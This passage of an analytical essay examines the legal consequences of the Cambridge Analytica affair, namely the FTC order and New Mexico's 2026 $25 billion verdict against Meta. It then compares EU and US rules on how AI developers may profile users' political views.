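- Facebook must cut off developers who do not certify that they follow its policies or cannot justify the data they request.

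The order also directly limits a few uses of data. Facebook may not use a phone number for advertising if the user supplied it for a security feature such as two-factor login. It must also get a user's express consent before using facial recognition in ways that materially exceed what it has already told them.

These limits are narrow. A Facebook employee who proposes to infer users' politics from their likes must document the risks, but the order doesn't forbid the inference. Rohit Chopra, one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it left Facebook's data collection and advertising business largely unchanged. The majority could answer that the FTC had no general privacy statute to enforce and might have won less in court. Both points are fair, and together they explain why the order regulates Facebook's procedures much more closely than its profiling, even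 though political profiling prompted it.

### The New Mexico trial

New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021 and did not join the other states' settlement. In a two-week trial in Santa Fe, jurors considered 29 statements that the company and its leaders made between 2010 and 2021. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) lists five subjects the statements covered: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the investigation it promised after the scandal. In one of the earliest, Zuckerberg told users, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone."

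On 25 September 2026 the jury found that 26 of the 29 statements were misleading. It counted 43,899,720 wilful deceptive or unfair practices. It also found one "unconscionable" practice for each of the five subjects, meaning that Facebook took advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. The state failed to prove some of its claims about the removal of harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026).

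The largest group of violations, more than 18.1 million or about 41 percent, concerned Facebook's response to the scandal. These violations came from the company's promises to investigate apps and notify users, not from the transfer of data to Kogan.

Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion on 21 October. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and he held that the facts justified the maximum, for a total of $219,498,600,000, before reducing it. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

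His reasons concerned what Facebook knew. Its executives used a "song sheet" to coordinate their public statements, and the company kept making promises after its own staff had found that it could not keep them. He found that when Facebook promised the app investigation, it knew that poor records and weak vetting of developers made a thorough one impossible. He called the investigation "willfully ineffective", as Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*. He also noted that users could not check Facebook's claims themselves.

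*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that, according to the order, Facebook notified users about only two apps out of thousands, although apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. The order also cites a private email about a privacy change, in which Zuckerberg wrote that the company should give people a chance to change their settings "but obviously don't encourage it".

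### Meta's defence and the counting of violations

At trial Meta's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated. The company also claimed a constitutional right to manage its platforms as it thinks best. After the judgment its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech". This argument is stronger for statements about hate speech and misinformation, where the state was close to judging editorial policy. It is weak for a factual promise to audit apps, since the US constitution gives little protection to false commercial claims.

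Meta's better argument concerns the jury's counting method, which greatly affects the total. The jury counted each statement once for every person in New Mexico who might have encountered it, an average of about 1.69 million people per statement. The state had 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. New Mexico did not show that any particular person had seen or relied on a statement.

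| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement once | 26 | $130,000 |
| Each Facebook user in the state once | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Each resident once | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Each statement, if a tenth of users saw it | 3.64 million | $18.2 billion |
| Each statement, for its whole potential audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

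An appeals court that allowed only one violation per resident would have to cut the $25 billion by more than half. If it allowed one violation per person for each statement they saw, the penalty would depend on evidence the state didn't present. Reaching $25 billion at $5,000 per violation would take five million violations, which would require about 14 percent of the state's Facebook users to have seen each statement. That is not implausible for remarks by Zuckerberg that news outlets repeated, but it is much less likely for a passage in a policy.

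Legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) said that Meta has good grounds for a reduction. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University thought the judgment's weakest point was the lack of proof that anyone saw the statements. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected double counting and asked how many times the same company can deceive one person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law thought the award's size alone would not defeat it, because the statute sets a penalty for each wilful violation. If Meta loses in the state courts, it could ask the US Supreme Court to decide whether the penalty is an excessive fine.

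Meta confirmed in its quarterly report, dated the same day as the judgment, that it intends to appeal and has set aside an undisclosed sum. Interest runs at 15 percent, or about $3.75 billion, a year. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take three or four years. Mathew postponed deciding whether to order changes to Facebook's conduct, including the independent monitor the state wants. That decision could matter more to users than the money, which would go to school construction and other public projects.

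### Whether late penalties deter

GSR made its last delivery to SCL in May 2015. The table shows how long after that date each payment came and compares the payment with the company's revenue in the year of the settlement or ruling. For 2026, it uses third-quarter revenue, which Meta (2026) reported as $64.6 billion.

| Payment | Years after the last delivery | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
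| ICO, £500,000 | 3.4 | 6 minutes |
| SEC, $100 million | 4.2 | 12 hours |
| FTC, $5 billion | 4.2 | 26 days |
| Users' class action, $725 million | 7.6 | 2 days |
| States and territories, $459.3 million | 11.3 | 16 hours |
| New Mexico, $25 billion | 11.4 | 36 days |

The payments are a smaller share of revenue than of profit. Fortune (2026) puts 2025 profit at roughly $60 billion, and at that rate the New Mexico penalty would equal about five months of profit.

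Delay reduces a penalty's weight at the time of the decision it is meant to influence. If a company discounts future costs at a yearly rate r, a penalty F that it pays after t years counts as:

F / (1 + r)^t

Discounted at 10 percent a year over 11 years, $25 billion comes to about $8.8 billion, roughly half of Facebook's 2015 revenue. No company would ignore a certain cost of that size, but nobody at Facebook in 2014 could have expected it. If they had put the chance at 5 percent, the expected cost would have been about $440 million, or 2.5 percent of 2015 revenue. The states' settlement, discounted the same way, comes to $161 million even if Facebook had been certain it would have to pay.

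Uncertainty therefore weakened the deterrent more than delay did. The amount also depended heavily on who sued. One state with 2.1 million people won over 50 times as much as 46 other states and two territories together accepted. The 15 percent interest gives Meta a reason not to prolong a hopeless appeal, but it did nothing to shorten the five years before the trial.

Share prices are poor evidence here. Meta's shares rose by as much as 7 percent after it published its results on the day of the judgment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), but investors may have expected the penalty to shrink, or may have liked the revenue figures.

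Even if a penalty of this kind were prompt and certain, it would deter only misleading statements, which a company can avoid by promising less. Facebook would have faced far fewer violations in New Mexico if it had never promised to audit apps and notify users. The rule is still useful because users and regulators rely on such promises, and a careful reader can at least treat a missing promise as a warning. But a company that takes guidance from the judgment is more likely to hire more lawyers to check its announcements than to collect less data.

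### Rules that apply to AI developers

| Rule | Status | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies since May 2018 | Mainly use |
| Proposed GDPR amendments on AI | European Commission proposal of November 2025 | Would relax limits on use |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Use |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Main rules apply since October 2025 | Use, plus disclosure |
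| FTC Act, ban on deceptive or unfair practices | In force, with inquiries into AI developers in 2026 | Mostly statements |
| State privacy laws in the US | In force in about 20 states | Use, mostly if the user objects |
| California's companion chatbot law | Applies since January 2026 | Disclosure and safety procedures |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Applies since May 2025 | Use and disclosure |

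Under the GDPR, an AI developer needs a legal ground to train on personal data. Consent is one, but developers often rely on "legitimate interests". The developer must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own, and those people can object. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on this ground to train on adults' public posts. The Commission's proposed amendments would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and operate AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the amendments.

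The GDPR is stricter about special categories of data, which include political opinions. A company generally needs explicit consent to use such data, even if it inferred the data rather than collecting it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these categories also cover information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. The case involved the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

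The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An advertisement tailored to a person's temperament would rarely meet all these conditions. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

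The regulation on political advertising responds much more directly to the Cambridge Analytica case. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit consent for this purpose. Even with consent, they may not use special categories of data to profile people for such advertisements. The first condition alone would have kept the friends of GSR's app users out of SCL's targeting, since GSR collected nothing from those friends. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, so there has been little chance to see how well regulators enforce them.

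The US has no equivalent federal law. The FTC can act against deception and against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including some on their privacy policies. Such demands are not findings of wrongdoing, but a request for privacy policies suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they did, as it did with Facebook.

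State privacy laws go further, mostly by letting residents opt out. The opt-outs commonly cover the sale of their data, targeted advertising, and profiling that leads to decisions about matters such as credit or housing. Many of these laws define targeted advertising as advertising based on data from other companies' sites and apps, so the opt-out may not cover a developer that chooses advertisements using only conversations with its own assistant. Maryland's law is unusual in limiting data collection to what is reasonably needed to provide a service the person requested.

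Chatbot laws mostly address dangers other than profiling. California requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Utah's law covers only mental health chatbots but is stricter about data. Suppliers may not use what a person types to choose which products to advertise to them, except the chatbot itself, and generally may not sell the conversations.

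### A developer that discloses political profiling

Suppose an AI developer tells users in plain words on its sign-up screen that it estimates their political views from their conversations, and that political campaigns can pay to show messages to the users it considers persuadable. It adds that campaigns never receive the conversations. The disclosure is accurate, and users must click to continue.

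New Mexico's main claims would fail because the developer would not have misled anyone. The state might still call the practice unconscionable, but a clear notice makes it hard to argue that the developer exploited people's ignorance. The FTC would have no case for deception. It could allege unfairness, but it would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid, even though they had read the notice and could have chosen another assistant. The SEC would have no case if the developer had told investors the same thing.

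Most state privacy laws would allow the profiling as well. The data stay with the developer, the advertisements use data from its own service, and the laws' lists of sensitive data usually omit political opinions. Residents of some states could demand access to their data or have them deleted. An outright state ban would face a First Amendment obstacle. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors, and political messages receive more protection than drug marketing.

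In the EU the same notice would not be enough. Clicking to continue is not explicit consent to the use of political opinions, particularly if refusing means losing the assistant. A separate, optional question might satisfy the GDPR, but the regulation on political advertising would still forbid the targeting because it involves profiling people by their political opinions. The AI Act would probably add nothing unless the messages were deceptive or exploited a vulnerable group.

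| Law | Lawful with a truthful notice? | Lawful with separate, explicit consent? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's law on deceptive practices | Probably | Probably |
| FTC Act | Probably | Probably |
| Most US state privacy laws | Yes, subject to users' requests | Yes |
| GDPR | No | Possibly |
| EU regulation on political advertising | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Usually | Usually |

Now suppose that no campaign pays. The developer uses its estimates of users' politics to adjust how the assistant answers ordinary questions about taxes or immigration, and discloses this too. Such answers may not be political advertising under the EU regulation, unless the developer designed them to influence a vote or legislation. The GDPR would still require explicit consent for the estimates. In most of the United States, the developer would only need to keep its notice accurate.
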